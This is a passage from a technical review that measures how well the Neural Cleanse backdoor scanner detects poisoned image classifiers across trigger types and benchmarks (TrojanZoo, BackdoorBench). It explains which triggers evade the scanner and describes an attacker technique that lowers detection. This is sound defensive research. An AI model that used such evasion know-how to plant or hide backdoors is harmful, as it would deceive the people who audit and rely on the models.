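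The Blend attack mixes a faint picture or noise pattern into the whole image, for example 80% image and 20% noise. Neural Cleanse's trigger formula can reproduce this exactly with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel. On a 32 by 32 image, that mask has a size of about 205 (0.2 · 1,024), more than three times the median mask size of 64 on the sample traffic-sign model. The attacker's trigger therefore doesn't guarantee that the target class will have a smaller mask than the clean classes.

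The scanner can still succeed if a smaller substitute trigger exists. The model may react more strongly to some parts of the noise than to others, and the search can put only those parts on the image, at full strength. Results in *CLIP-Inspector* fit this explanation. On its prompt-tuned CLIP models, the average mask size was 575 for a blended trigger, compared with 9,875 for clean models.

The WaNet attack bends the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its value from a point nearby. If a pixel has brightness 100 and its neighbor has 180, shifting by half a pixel gives 140, but if the neighbor also has 100, the shift changes nothing. The mask formula uses only the pixel's own brightness, so it must give the same output in both cases. No fixed mask and pattern can therefore copy the warp, and the attacker's trigger sets no upper limit on the mask size. On the CLIP models in *CLIP-Inspector*,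 the average mask size for WaNet was 4,896, more than eight times the size for the blend.

**Color rounding.** BppAttack reduces the number of colors in the picture and uses dithering (scattered small variations) to hide the steps. If the attack rounds brightness to multiples of 32, then 100 becomes 96 and 120 becomes 128. To do the same, the mask formula would have to satisfy

(1 − m) · 100 + m · Δ = 96 and (1 − m) · 120 + m · Δ = 128

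Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − m) · 20 = 32, so m = −0.6, which is not an allowed mask value. Rounding moves the two values further apart, which blending with a fixed color cannot do.

**Input-specific triggers.** The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD) generates a different trigger for each image, and each trigger is meant to fail on other images. "Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack" tests this by applying one image's trigger to another. The attack tries to rule out the kind of shared trigger that Neural Cleanse searches for.

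In the last three cases, any small mask for the target class is a side effect of the attack. If the model has also learned to respond to some fixed pattern, the scanner finds it, but the reasoning behind the method gives no grounds to expect that the model will have learned one.

### Detection rates by trigger type

Two papers that introduce competing scanners have measured Neural Cleanse on all these triggers. Xu and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of network and attack. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, which proposes CSO, used 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack and scanned each model five times from different random starting points. The table gives Neural Cleanse's detection rate, as a share of models for Xu and colleagues and a share of scans for the CSO paper.

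| Competing scanner | Dataset and network | Clean models flagged | Patch (BadNets) | Blend | Warp (WaNet) | Input-specific (IAD) | Color rounding (Bpp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121 | 0% | 93% | 98% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| BAN | GTSRB, ResNet18 | Not reported | 100% | Not reported | 40% | 0% | 65% |
| CSO | CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 28% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
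| CSO | GTSRB, MobileNet | 38% | 72% | 54% | 72% | 10% | 100% |
| CSO | TinyImageNet (40 classes), ResNet-34 | 90% | 100% | 86% | 38% | 0% | 30% |

Patches and blends were the easiest triggers to detect in nearly every test. If the implementations ignored abnormally large masks, the high detection rates for blends mean that the search usually found a compact substitute. Detection rates for warps, input-specific triggers and color rounding were low overall but varied widely. In the CSO tests, Neural Cleanse never detected color rounding on CIFAR-10 but always detected it on GTSRB. The network and the dataset both changed between those two tests, so we can't say which caused the difference.

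In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had an average accuracy of 60.6%, against 97.2% for BAN. The average covers clean models and five attacks, three of which use triggers that the mask formula can't reproduce. On just the clean models, patch attacks and blend attacks, Neural Cleanse also averaged 97.2%. It beat BAN on blends, with 59 detections out of 60 against 55. Xu and colleagues note that newer scanners did worse than Neural Cleanse on the two simple attacks.

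They also chose the baseline's settings, which they describe as the default hyperparameters of TrojanZoo's implementation, with 100 epochs per class, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1% of the training images. TrojanZoo's documentation lists 10 epochs and a learning rate of 0.1, so a reader who uses the documented defaults will run a different search. The longer run is probably better because it gives the rule that adjusts λ time to work.

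Xu and colleagues tuned other baselines. FeatureRE failed even on patch triggers with its original settings, so they loosened its constraints. Unicorn flagged every model, including the clean ones, until they adjusted its limits. They mention no such tuning for Neural Cleanse, and its results on patches gave them no obvious reason to try. We don't know whether other settings would have raised its rates on warps or color rounding.

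The CSO tests were harder for the scanner. They gave Neural Cleanse only ten clean images per class and used the lowest poisoning ratio at which the attack still worked, which was 0.1% for patches on CIFAR-10. They also counted a scan as a detection only if it identified the right target class, while Xu and colleagues counted every backdoored model that the scanner flagged. The CSO percentages are less precise than they look, because 50 scans of ten models are much weaker evidence about new models than scans of 50 different models would be.

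The two papers disagree most on clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of Xu and colleagues' 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, which puts the false positive rate below about 6%, but in the CSO tests it flagged 28% of the scans of clean CIFAR-10 models. On the 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, it flagged 90% of clean models, more than the 60% that the normal assumption predicts for 40 classes. Its perfect score for patches on that dataset is still meaningful because the scanner had to name the class. Xu and colleagues tested no clean models on GTSRB, where several other groups found many false alarms.

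### Triggers that work only on some classes

The standard scan isn't designed to find triggers that work only on images from certain classes, but such triggers are hard to plant with ordinary poisoning. If an attacker stamps a patch on images of one class and relabels them, the model usually learns to react to the patch on images of other classes too. This effect, known as collateral damage, helps the scanner detect the backdoor. In the CSO tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected 94% of patch backdoors that were meant to work only on images from a single class.

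*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* also describes a way for the attacker to remove that advantage. The attacker stamps the trigger on some images from the other classes as well but leaves their labels correct, so the model learns to ignore the trigger there. Adding as many of these images as there were mislabeled ones (another 0.1% of the training set) cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate for patches from 94% to 48%. For a trigger of a single changed pixel, the rate fell from 78% to 10%. On GTSRB, with seven source classes, the rate for patches fell from 90% to 44%. The attacker only needs to be able to add images to the training data.

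Xu and colleagues tested a stronger attack called SSDT, which works on one source class and varies the trigger from image to image. Neural Cleanse missed all 20 models, as did three of the four other existing scanners they tried. Only their improved version of BTI-DBF caught them.

### Many classes and weak backdoors

Few of these tests go beyond small images and a few dozen classes. Xu and colleagues evaluated BAN on two datasets with 200 classes but left out Neural Cleanse because it required too much computation. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the defenses they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Their own tests of Neural Cleanse went up to 100 classes, on CIFAR-100. The scanner detected patch triggers across the different networks there but missed Narcissus, an attack that poisons only images already in the target class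 and leaves their labels unchanged.

Their results also show that scanners sometimes miss a backdoor because the attack itself barely worked. They report each attack's success rate before any defense, averaged over several poisoning ratios. On CIFAR-100, warps worked on only 34% to 48% of triggered images. Blends worked on 37% to 51% with the convolutional networks but on 99.5% with the transformer. On MNIST, Narcissus worked on fewer than 0.2% of images, so there was practically no backdoor to find, and Abad and colleagues consider low detection there reasonable.

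Neural Cleanse's success target is 99%, so even a perfect reconstruction of a trigger that works on 45% of images would not count. This particularly affects comparisons between networks. If the same poisoning recipe produces a backdoor that works half the time on one network and nearly always on another, a difference in detection rates may reflect the strength of the backdoors more than how well the scanner handles each architecture.

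## What TrojanZoo found

When each group trains its own models and runs its own copy of a scanner, results can differ because of the attack, the network or the code. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) removes some of that uncertainty by comparing eight attacks and twelve defenses in a benchmark with fixed code and settings. Four of the defenses reconstruct triggers: Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and DeepInspect.

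### One codebase for every attack and scanner

TrojanZoo is an open-source PyTorch codebase that contains all the attacks, defenses and metrics used in the benchmark. Pang and colleagues used it to make ten backdoored models for each attack and setting, and ran every defense with one set of default parameters. Neural Cleanse therefore ran the short search of 10 epochs per class, which may end before the rule for adjusting λ takes effect.

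In the main comparison, the trigger was an opaque 3 by 3 pixel square, which covers 0.9% of a 32 by 32 image. Liu and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, so this one should not have been too large to detect. The backdoors worked on 93.3% to 100% of triggered images.

Pang and colleagues posted the TrojanZoo paper in December 2020 and published a revised version at a European security conference in 2022. The revision added a ± figure to each average anomaly index but left the averages unchanged, so the scans date from 2020 and cover no later attacks or scanners.

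### Anomaly indices by attack

The table gives the average anomaly index of the true target class for each of the eight attacks. Two of them are BadNets and TrojanNN, which is the Trojan Attack from the original Neural Cleanse tests. Three others use a trigger that looks like a reflection, a trigger that can appear anywhere in the image, and a trigger optimized jointly with the model. The remaining three are a latent backdoor, meant to survive later retraining; a backdoor in a module added to the network; and adversarial embedding, meant to hide the backdoor from defenses.

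| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 ± 0.65 | 3.26 ± 0.77 | 3.02 ± 0.81 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 ± 0.47 | 2.49 ± 0.49 | 4.16 ± 1.33 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |
| Reflection | 2.48 ± 0.51 | 2.32 ± 0.51 | 4.10 ± 1.27 | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
| Random position | 2.44 ± 0.38 | 2.15 ± 0.29 | 15.55 ± 6.59 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Latent | 2.12 ± 0.20 | 2.01 ± 0.63 | 2.88 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |
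| Added module | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | Not applicable | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Adversarial embedding | 2.67 ± 0.51 | 2.44 ± 0.22 | 8.45 ± 3.22 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Jointly optimized | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 1.89 ± 0.19 | 3.15 ± 0.43 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |

Neural Cleanse's average score was above the detection threshold of 2 on six of the eight attacks. It failed completely on the attack that adds a module to the network. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the attack leaving the original network intact. They also found that this backdoor works only when the trigger is almost fully opaque, which suggests a more specific reason. The search starts from a partly transparent trigger, and because the module doesn't respond to it, the optimizer has no gradient to follow. An operator who knows the intended architecture could find this backdoor without a scanner by noticing the extra module.

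The jointly optimized attack also averaged below 2, at 1.66. Pang and colleagues explain that it changes the model as little as possible. They invented this attack, and the TrojanZoo repository also hosts the code for the paper that introduced it. They had more practice with this attack than with the others, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

TABOR did about as well as Neural Cleanse, with a higher average on three attacks and a lower one on five, but took more than twice as long (4,200 seconds per model against 1,800). In Guo and colleagues' test, TABOR did much better, finding the right class in 100 of 100 models against 54 for Neural Cleanse. TrojanZoo's version of TABOR may be incomplete, which could explain the difference. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) says that TABOR adds penalties on large, scattered or badly placed triggers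 and replaces mask size in the outlier test with a new measure of trigger quality. Pang and colleagues describe TABOR only as Neural Cleanse with an added regularizer, so their version may lack the new measure, which helped most in Guo and colleagues' test.

DeepInspect uses a generative network to produce its candidate triggers. Its average anomaly index never exceeds 0.76, even on BadNets. If mask sizes are normally distributed, half of all clean classes score above 0.67, so the target class did not stand out. The failure may be due as much to the TrojanVision port as to the method, because the port sets one of DeepInspect's two "gamma" parameters to zero by default, which may switch off part of the search.

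ABS has the highest average on six of the seven attacks it can scan, but these attackers did not try to evade it. When Pang and colleagues added ABS's cost function to the training of the jointly optimized attack, the attack evaded ABS better.

### From an average index to a detection rate

An average index is not a detection rate, but a reader can estimate one from it. Suppose that the ± figure is the standard deviation across the ten models and that the indices are roughly normally distributed. The share of models above the threshold is then

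estimated detection rate = Φ((average − 2) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For Neural Cleanse on BadNets, (3.08 − 2) / 0.65 = 1.66, and Φ(1.66) is about 95%. The table applies the formula to three scanners. DeepInspect's estimates are all zero.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse (estimate) | TABOR (estimate) | ABS (estimate) |
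|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| TrojanNN | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Reflection | 83% | 73% | 95% |
| Random position | 88% | 70% | 98% |
| Latent | 73% | 51% | Over 99% |
| Added module | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Adversarial embedding | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Jointly optimized | 9% | 28% | Over 99% |

A method's average index can be a misleading guide to its estimated rate. On random-position triggers, ABS's average is more than six times that of Neural Cleanse, but their estimated rates are 98% and 88%, because ABS's scores vary far more from model to model. Near the threshold, small differences in the average matter a lot. On latent backdoors, the averages for Neural Cleanse and TABOR differ by only 0.11, but their estimated rates are 73% and 51%.

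These estimates are rough, partly because Pang and colleagues don't label the ± figures for the indices, although they label those in their other defense tables as standard deviations. If the figures were standard errors of the mean, the true spread would be about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). Neural Cleanse's rates for BadNets, latent and jointly optimized backdoors would be 70%, 58% and 33% instead of 95%, 73% and 9%.

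An average over ten models is also imprecise. For latent backdoors, a 95% interval for the true average runs from about 1.98 to 2.26, which corresponds to detection rates between 45% and 91%. If all ten models started from the same clean network, the spread among them would understate the spread among unrelated models.

The factor of 1.4826 could matter even more. Pang and colleagues define the index as the deviation from the median divided by the MAD and don't mention the factor. They probably applied it, since they say an index above 2 means an anomaly with over 95% probability, a figure that assumes the scaling. If they didn't, the correct threshold on their scale would be 2.97, the estimate for BadNets would fall to 57%, and Neural Cleanse would flag fewer than 30% of the models for every other attack.

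The estimates count only flags on the true target class, so the share of backdoored models that a scanner flags on any class could be higher.

### How well the scanners recovered the trigger

Pang and colleagues also compared the reconstructed triggers with the real one, which has a mask size of 9. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pixels in both triggers divided by the number in either. It is undefined for the random-position attack, where the trigger has no fixed position.

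| Attack | Neural Cleanse: mask size | Neural Cleanse: overlap | ABS: mask size | ABS: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.98 | 0.55 | 17.74 | 0.42 |
| TrojanNN | 4.65 | 0.70 | 17.91 | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 2.64 | 0.89 | 17.60 | 0.70 |
| Random position | 3.53 | Undefined | 16.00 | Undefined |
| Latent | 7.52 | 0.21 | 17.29 | 0.42 |
| Added module | 35.16 | 0.00 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
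| Adversarial embedding | 5.84 | 0.42 | 17.46 | 0.31 |
| Jointly optimized | 8.63 | 0.13 | 17.67 | 0.31 |

On BadNets, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs is a little over half the size of the real one and partly covers it. The model evidently learned to respond to part of the square trigger, so the search could succeed without restoring the rest.

All 20 overlap values for Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS equal k / (17 − k), to two decimals, for some whole number k. This is the overlap between exactly eight reconstructed pixels and the nine real ones when k pixels coincide. The published definition counts every nonzero pixel of the mask, but the program probably kept only the eight strongest. Averages over ten models would not all equal these fractions, so each value probably comes from a single model. If so, Neural Cleanse's 0.55 on BadNets means that six of the eight pixels were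 in the right place, and ABS's 0.42 means that five were.

Pang and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse and TABOR recover triggers better than ABS, although ABS detects more backdoors. They attribute this to ABS building its trigger from the single most abnormal neuron. One such neuron is enough to detect the backdoor, but the real trigger may act through several, in which case ABS recovers only part of it. ABS's recovered triggers did overlap best with the real ones on the latent and jointly optimized attacks, whose triggers, they say, tend to depend on few neurons.

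A simpler explanation for the mask sizes is that TrojanZoo sets ABS's maximum trigger size to 16 and penalizes the mask only weakly until it passes that size. ABS's masks all measure between 16.00 and 17.91, whatever the attack, so they reflect the limit and not the backdoor. The gap in overlap is also small, and it reverses on two of the six attacks where the measure applies to both scanners.

### Scanning repaired models

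The December 2020 version tests unlearning, which repairs a model by retraining it with the reconstructed trigger. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor afterwards. But when Pang and colleagues scanned the repaired model with ABS, it found a trigger of size 16 for each of the ten classes, with a success rate of about 94% in each case. Before the repair, only the true target class had both a small mask and a high success rate. They conclude that unlearning tends to introduce new vulnerabilities.

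Both scans need checking before anyone relies on their results. After the repair, ABS's ten success rates all lie between 93.9% and 95.0%, which is surprisingly uniform for ten separate searches and close to these networks' accuracy on clean images. A program that mistakenly counted correctly classified images would produce the same pattern. In the Neural Cleanse scan, the reconstructed trigger for every class worked on only 9% to 10% of images, which is what a trigger with no effect would score on a ten-class test set. A mask can always grow until it forces a class, so these searches did not finish, and their "clean" result is weak evidence.

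### Other networks and trigger definitions

Pang and colleagues repeated the scans on three networks (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG13) with square triggers of 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, each either opaque or 80% transparent. These results appear only as charts in the appendix, without printed averages or spreads, so they can't be converted into detection rates.

Differences in attack strength complicate any comparison between these settings. With a 3 by 3 trigger at 80% transparency on CIFAR-10, BadNets worked on only 72.4% of images, the random-position attack on 11.5% and the added module on 10.3%. The last two rates are close to the 10% expected from a trigger with no effect, so a low index for those attacks is not evidence against the scanner. The latent and jointly optimized backdoors still worked on every image. The attacks were also generally strongest on ResNet, weaker on DenseNet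 and weakest on VGG.

The two weights in the paper's trigger formula must be swapped to match how the paper uses transparency. The formula mixes the image x and the pattern p as (1 − α)x + αp, where α is the transparency, so the image is unchanged when α is 0. But Pang and colleagues treat α = 0 as a fully opaque trigger. Their mask is also the reverse of Neural Cleanse's, with a value of 1 where the image stays unchanged.

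### No index for clean models

The paper's index table omits the values for clean models in both versions, although its caption lists them and the text describes how to obtain them, by taking the largest index in each clean model. Without these values, readers can't calculate an AUC for any scanner, or a false positive rate to compare with the estimated detection rates above.

This gap matters most when comparing scanners. ABS may have the highest indices because it separates backdoored models well, or because it gives all models high scores. *MM-BD* found that Neural Cleanse often raises false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 models, which suggests caution about its scores. The average of 1.66 for the jointly optimized attack is also close to the score of about 1.5 that the most extreme class of a clean ten-class model would get if mask sizes are normally distributed.

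### Comparison with the original paper

TrojanZoo supports the Neural Cleanse paper's central claim that the scanner flags models backdoored with small, fixed patches. Its results also match Wang and colleagues' finding that the triggers reconstructed for BadNets are smaller than the real trigger and in the same place.

The margin is smaller than in the original tests, however. Wang and colleagues reported an index above 3 for all six of their backdoored models, four of which used BadNets. Estimated the same way as before, only about 55% of TrojanZoo's BadNets models would exceed 3, and the chance that four such models would all do so is about 9%. Pang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for BadNets, compared with at least 10% in the original tests, and their triggers worked on 93.3% of images instead of more than 97%. Weaker backdoors and a short search could both have reduced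 the margin.

The margin also depends on the masks of the clean classes. The reflection attack left the smallest target mask, 2.64, yet its index is lower than that of BadNets, whose target mask was 4.98. The clean classes' masks must have been either smaller or more varied in the reflection models. Even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger can't raise the index much in such models.

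## What BackdoorBench found

TrojanZoo published anomaly indices for Neural Cleanse but no detection rate. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers more datasets, networks and poisoning ratios, but also reports no detection rate, because it treats Neural Cleanse as a repair method. It attacks a model, runs the defense, and measures how well the backdoor still works. Its tables are detailed enough, though, to work out how often the scanner flagged a model.

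### Two editions

The 2022 edition runs eight attacks against nine defenses on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and five convolutional networks. The poisoning ratios are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The advertised total of 8,000 "pairs" includes runs without a defense, so Neural Cleanse accounts for at most 800 of them. Some of those 800 are impossible because two of the attacks poison only images of the target class. On CIFAR-100, for example, each class holds 1% of the images, which rules out a 10% ratio for these attacks.

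Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, expanded the code to 20 attacks and 32 defenses and ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses. They kept the datasets and ratios but changed most of the networks, which are now PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19 with batch normalization, ConvNeXt-tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16. They report 11,492 of the 15,360 pairs in a full grid, so about a quarter are missing. The later journal version of *BackdoorBench* has the same number of pairs and differs mainly in having 23 analysis tools instead of 18.

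### What the scores measure

Both editions report clean accuracy, ASR, and robust accuracy after the defense. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. It matters because a repaired model can stop assigning triggered images to the target class and still misclassify them. In one case, Neural Cleanse cut the ASR from 99.9% to 7.0%, but the model classified only 62.0% of the triggered images correctly and assigned the other 31% to classes that were neither the target nor the true class.

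The 2024 edition adds the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the change in ASR with the change in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, accuracy drop) + 1) / 2

If the defense doesn't change the model, both drops are zero and the DER is 0.5. The table applies the formula to four Neural Cleanse results on CIFAR-10 from the first edition.

| Case | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
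|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on PreAct-ResNet18, repaired | 91.3% → 89.1% | 95.0% → 1.3% | 0.96 |
| Sine-wave trigger on PreAct-ResNet18, untouched | 84.5% → 84.5% | 98.3% → 98.3% | 0.50 |
| Patch on ViT-B/16, "repaired" | 94.6% → 36.1% | 94.1% → 11.1% | 0.62 |
| Patch on MobileNetV3, backdoor never worked | 84.5% → 76.7% | 3.3% → 3.2% | 0.46 |

The transformer in the third row is useless after the repair, yet it scores higher than the untouched model. Averages are also hard to interpret, because a defense that fully repairs half of the models and leaves the rest unchanged has the same average DER, about 0.75, as one that halves the ASR of every model.

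### Counting missed detections

According to the BackdoorBench documentation, the program fine-tunes the model only if it classifies a reconstructed trigger as real, and otherwise returns the model unchanged. Wu, Chen and colleagues confirm in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* that the ASR stays high when detection fails. They also list every CIFAR-10 result before and after each defense, so a missed detection appears as a row where nothing changed.

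The rule is easy to apply because clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy all stay within 0.04 percentage points of their old values in the untouched models counted below, whereas fine-tuning moves at least one of them much further. The small shifts in the untouched models are presumably numerical noise.

The table gives the ASR before and after Neural Cleanse on PreAct-ResNet18, by poisoning ratio. BadNets and the label-consistent attack use patches. The other six use a blended picture, a sine wave, a smooth low-frequency pattern, a hidden string that alters each image slightly differently (SSBA), a trigger generated for each image (input-aware), and a warp (WaNet).

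| Attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.2 → 1.3 | 50.1 → 0.6 | 74.7 → 0.9 | 88.7 → 1.2 | 95.0 → 1.3 |
| Label-consistent | 4.7, untouched | 18.6 → 4.1 | 90.6 → 3.7 | 99.5 → 3.6 | 99.9 → 7.0 |
| Blended | 56.1 → 26.8 | 93.3 → 60.7 | 94.9 → 65.9 | 99.6, untouched | 99.9, untouched |
| Sine wave | 41.3 → 16.0 | 82.4, untouched | 83.4, untouched | 97.1, untouched | 98.3, untouched |
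| Low-frequency | 12.7 → 4.6 | 75.1, untouched | 86.5, untouched | 98.0, untouched | 99.3 → 1.4 |
| SSBA | 1.6, untouched | 35.7, untouched | 73.4 → 1.2 | 94.9 → 0.8 | 97.9 → 0.6 |
| Input-aware | 47.3, untouched | 56.1, untouched | 79.2, untouched | 90.2, untouched | 98.3 → 0.8 |
| WaNet | 0.8 → 0.9 | 1.1, untouched | 12.6, untouched | 85.5, untouched | 89.7 → 7.5 |

Many attacks barely worked at low poisoning ratios, so misses should be counted only among the backdoors that worked. Across all five networks, 100 of the 200 attacked models had an ASR of at least 50%. Neural Cleanse flagged 57 of those and missed 43. It flagged 27 of the 46 models with an ASR of at least 90%, so weak backdoors don't explain the misses.

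| Attack | Models with ASR of 50% or more | Missed by Neural Cleanse | ASR below 20% after Neural Cleanse | ASR below 20% after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Label-consistent | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Blended | 19 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Sine wave | 18 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Low-frequency | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| SSBA | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Input-aware | 17 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| WaNet | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
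| All | 100 | 43 | 49 | 30 |

The two patch attacks account for 18 of the 100 models, and Neural Cleanse missed one of those 18. That agrees with TrojanZoo and the patch results of Xu and colleagues. The sine wave is the hardest trigger here because it changes pixel values by up to 40 levels across the whole image, which the mask formula can copy only with a large mask. Brightening a pixel from 100 to 140 takes a mask value of at least 40 / 155, or about 0.26, even with a white pattern.

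The scanner caught eight of the nine SSBA models, which is surprising because SSBA's trigger differs from image to image. Wu and colleagues observed that a model trained on one hidden string often responds to many other strings of the same length. If the model has learned something common to all of them, one fixed pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor.

Differences between networks were smaller. Neural Cleanse missed 30% of the working backdoors on DenseNet-161 and between 45% and 50% on each of the other four networks.

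Each of these results comes from a single run with random seed 0. When Wu and colleagues repeated the PreAct-ResNet18 runs with five seeds, the ASR after Neural Cleanse varied widely, which they attributed to a "very unstable" detection step. An individual cell in the first table could therefore easily change in a rerun. The total of 57 out of 100 is more stable, with an exact 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, but it still depends on the mix of attacks.

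### Models whose backdoor never worked

The benchmark doesn't include scans of clean models, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from it. The models where the attack failed are a rough substitute. In 68 of the 200 models, the trigger sent fewer than 10% of images to the target class, which is close to what an ordinary classifier would do by mistake. Neural Cleanse flagged 25 of these 68 models (37%). Of the 43 models with an ASR below 5%, it flagged 18 (42%).

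These models trained on some poisoned images, so the scanner may have correctly detected a faint backdoor in a few of them. But the rate is close to the one *MM-BD* measured on clean CIFAR-10 models, and far from the zero that Xu and colleagues found.

A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than the 57% detection rate suggests. If half of a collection of models had a working backdoor and the rest were like these 68, only about 61% of the flagged models would have one (57 / (57 + 37)). Repairing falsely flagged models also damaged them. For example, repair lowered the clean accuracy of a MobileNetV3 model with a failed 1% BadNets attack by almost eight points.

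### How much of the repair is fine-tuning

A low ASR after Neural Cleanse doesn't prove that the scanner found the right class. The repair is unlearning, which includes retraining on clean images, and that retraining alone can weaken a backdoor even if the reconstructed trigger belongs to the wrong class. (The supplement twice describes the repair as pruning, but its settings include an "unlearning ratio", and the documentation describes fine-tuning.)

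The benchmark's results for fine-tuning alone show how large this effect is. Fine-tuning, also on 5% of the training data, brought the ASR below 20% in 30 of the 100 models with a working backdoor, compared with 49 for Neural Cleanse. For sine-wave and warping triggers, fine-tuning every model without scanning would have done better than Neural Cleanse, which repairs only the models it flags.

The 57 flagged models fall into three groups:

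- In 22, fine-tuning alone would have brought the ASR below 20%, so the result says nothing about which class the scanner flagged.
- In 27, fine-tuning alone left the ASR above 20% and Neural Cleanse cut it below 17%. In all but one of these, the gap between the two methods was more than 18 points, so the reconstructed trigger probably did the work.
- In the other 8, the backdoor survived the repair, with an ASR between 27% and 66%.

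In three of those eight, Neural Cleanse did about as well as fine-tuning or worse. For example, a sine-wave backdoor on MobileNetV3 still worked on 60.4% of images after Neural Cleanse and on 53.2% after fine-tuning. We would expect this if the scanner had flagged the wrong class, but a poor reconstruction of the right trigger could have the same effect. If detection required flagging the right class, the rate would be below 57%, but we can't calculate it from these tables.

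### Why the ASR rises and then falls

More poisoned images do not always make a backdoor harder to remove. In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, the ASR after Neural Cleanse first rises with the poisoning ratio and then drops sharply. Wu and colleagues saw similar curves for three other defenses that involve fine-tuning, and they explain all four the same way. At moderate ratios, the model fits clean images so well that fine-tuning barely changes its weights. At high ratios, the fit is worse, so fine-tuning changes the weights more and disturbs the backdoor.

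That explanation doesn't fit the 2022 numbers for Neural Cleanse. On PreAct-ResNet18, ASR for the low-frequency, input-aware and WaNet backdoors rises up to 5% and collapses at 10%. It rises because the scanner had not flagged these models at 5%, so they were not fine-tuned and kept whatever ASR the attack achieved. It collapses because the scanner flagged them at 10%. Because detection is this unstable, some of the collapses may be luck.

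The evidence for the explanation is also narrower than it looks, even for plain fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with the label-consistent attack, where the model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning ratio but only 92% at 10%. This attack poisons only the target class, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is exactly one class, so at that ratio the model never sees an unmodified target-class image in training. Misclassifying most of that class would account for the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning then reintroduces normal images of the class, which could break the link between trigger and label. Input-aware backdoors don't have this peculiarity but also became much easier to remove at 10%, so there must be some other cause as well.

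The detection rate rises with the poisoning ratio. Among working backdoors, Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 14 at 0.5%, 8 of 18 at 1%, 18 of 31 at 5% and 24 of 36 at 10%. Part of the rise comes from the mix of attacks. At 0.5%, BadNets worked on only one of the five networks, while the sine wave and the blend worked on four each, so most of the working backdoors were of kinds that are harder to detect.

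### A transformer, and the other three datasets

The supplement includes a small test on ViT-B/16. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained model on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, using six different attacks. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the six resulting models, missing only the one with the sine-wave trigger. Raj and colleagues had found that Neural Cleanse failed on pure transformers, but they also checked whether it identified the right target class, which Wu and colleagues did not do in this test.

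The repair cut clean accuracy in all five flagged models, from 87–96% to 36–46%. Plain fine-tuning caused a similar drop in five of its six runs. The cause is probably the fine-tuning recipe, which Wu and colleagues reused unchanged from the convolutional networks. A low ASR doesn't show that the repair worked if the model gets most clean images wrong.

The supplement gives exact Neural Cleanse results only for CIFAR-10. The results for CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet are on the benchmark's online leaderboard, and the papers plot a selection of them. The count of 43 misses in 100 therefore covers only CIFAR-10.

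In the charts, most defenses had a high DER against BadNets and a low one against the blended trigger on all four datasets. DER fell for most defenses on Tiny ImageNet. Models also recovered the correct class less often on datasets with more classes, which Wu and colleagues expected because there are more wrong answers to choose from.

### Which methods got in

Wu and colleagues included only methods that are easy to implement and reproduce. They left out those with too many hyperparameters or with results that vary too much between runs at the same settings, but they don't name the methods they rejected. The 32 defenses do not include TABOR or ABS, the two successors with the largest reported gains over Neural Cleanse.

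The rule makes sense for a benchmark that must run thousands of experiments with fixed settings for each method. But it excludes the methods whose published numbers most need checking. A scanner that works only after careful tuning would be left out, and readers could mistake its absence from the tables for an oversight.

BackdoorBench also includes very few defenses comparable to Neural Cleanse. In the 2022 edition, Neural Cleanse is the only one of the nine defenses that decides whether a model has a backdoor. The 2024 edition has two, Neural Cleanse and AEVA (spelled "AVEA" in the paper). The other defenses clean the training data, repair the model without first checking it for a backdoor, or inspect single inputs. BackdoorBench can therefore show how Neural Cleanse behaves across attacks, but not how it ranks against other scanners.

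## What the TrojAI competition found

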